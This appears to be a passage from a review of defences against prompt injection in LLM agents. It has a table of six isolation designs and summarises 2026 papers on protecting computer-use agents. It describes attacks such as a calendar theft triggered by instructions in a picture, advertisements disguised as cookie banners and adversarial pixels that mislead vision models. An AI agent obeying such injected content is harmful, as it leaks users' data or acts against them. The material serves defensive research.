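| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Influence the agent through those results | Affect the choice if they are in the user's own request | The agent can do only what developers foresaw |
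| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its actions before reading outside data | Add actions to the plan | Change the content of planned actions, such as an email's text | Later steps cannot depend freely on what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Get their own document misclassified | The task must divide into separate documents |
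| Dual model: one model reads outside data, another plans and uses tools | Reach the model that has tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns | The planner cannot react to what the data says |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program before any data arrives | Change the program | Corrupt the data that passes through it | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Shape the answer directly from the request | Distort the earlier step, such as a database search | The answer may ignore details of the request |

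A fixed plan would have prevented the calendar theft. The user had asked only about a picture, so the plan would have contained no step that read the calendar or sent an email, and instructions in the picture could not have added one. This is true no matter how well the encoder works.

A plan is less safe when its steps are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan only lets it find and move files. An injected instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. They work through ten applications this way but did not build or measure any of the designs, so their statements about usefulness are judgments.

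Agents that operate a computer from screenshots are a harder case, because they usually need to look at the screen before each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents one whose planner never receives the screen. The planner writes a complete program in advance, with branches for situations that may arise, such as a cookie banner. As the program runs, a separate vision model tells it what is on the screen and where. An attacker cannot add an action to the program but can influence which branch it takes.

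Foerster and colleagues got an agent to click an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. They also altered an advertisement's pixels so that the vision model gave a wrong but plausible location for a button. They had chosen a different vision model for the second check because adversarial images rarely transfer between models, but it failed to catch the error. Using different encoders therefore doesn't guarantee that two checks will fail independently.

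The isolation reduced the agent's performance. Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured this on 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 28%.

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced this drawback by having the planner write a short new program at every step. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The system first covers all untrusted parts of the screen, including the review, with labelled placeholders. The planner then writes a program that types the review's text into that field, and an isolated model supplies the text. Because the system finds the field on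 the covered screen, the review can determine what the agent types but not where it types.

In 6,000 runs on 400 web tasks without attacks, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for Foerster and colleagues' design. Its security rests on a proof rather than these tests, and the proof assumes that the software knows which parts of the screen an outsider could control. On a website, the page's underlying code can provide this information if the site's developer is trustworthy, but a screenshot alone does not.

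Mistakes in the labelling are less dangerous if the rules list what to trust and hide everything else. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that a missing rule then hides too much instead of letting an attack through. The paper also describes a stricter system that limits the isolated model's answers to a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can make such an answer wrong but cannot put an instruction in it. The restriction would also prevent the agent from copying a review.

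None of these designs ensures that the model describes an image correctly. This matters little when the attacker needs the agent to send an email, but a hospital's model can do harm just by describing a tumour as healthy tissue. If an attacker causes that error with a small perturbation, only a more robust encoder or backbone can prevent it.
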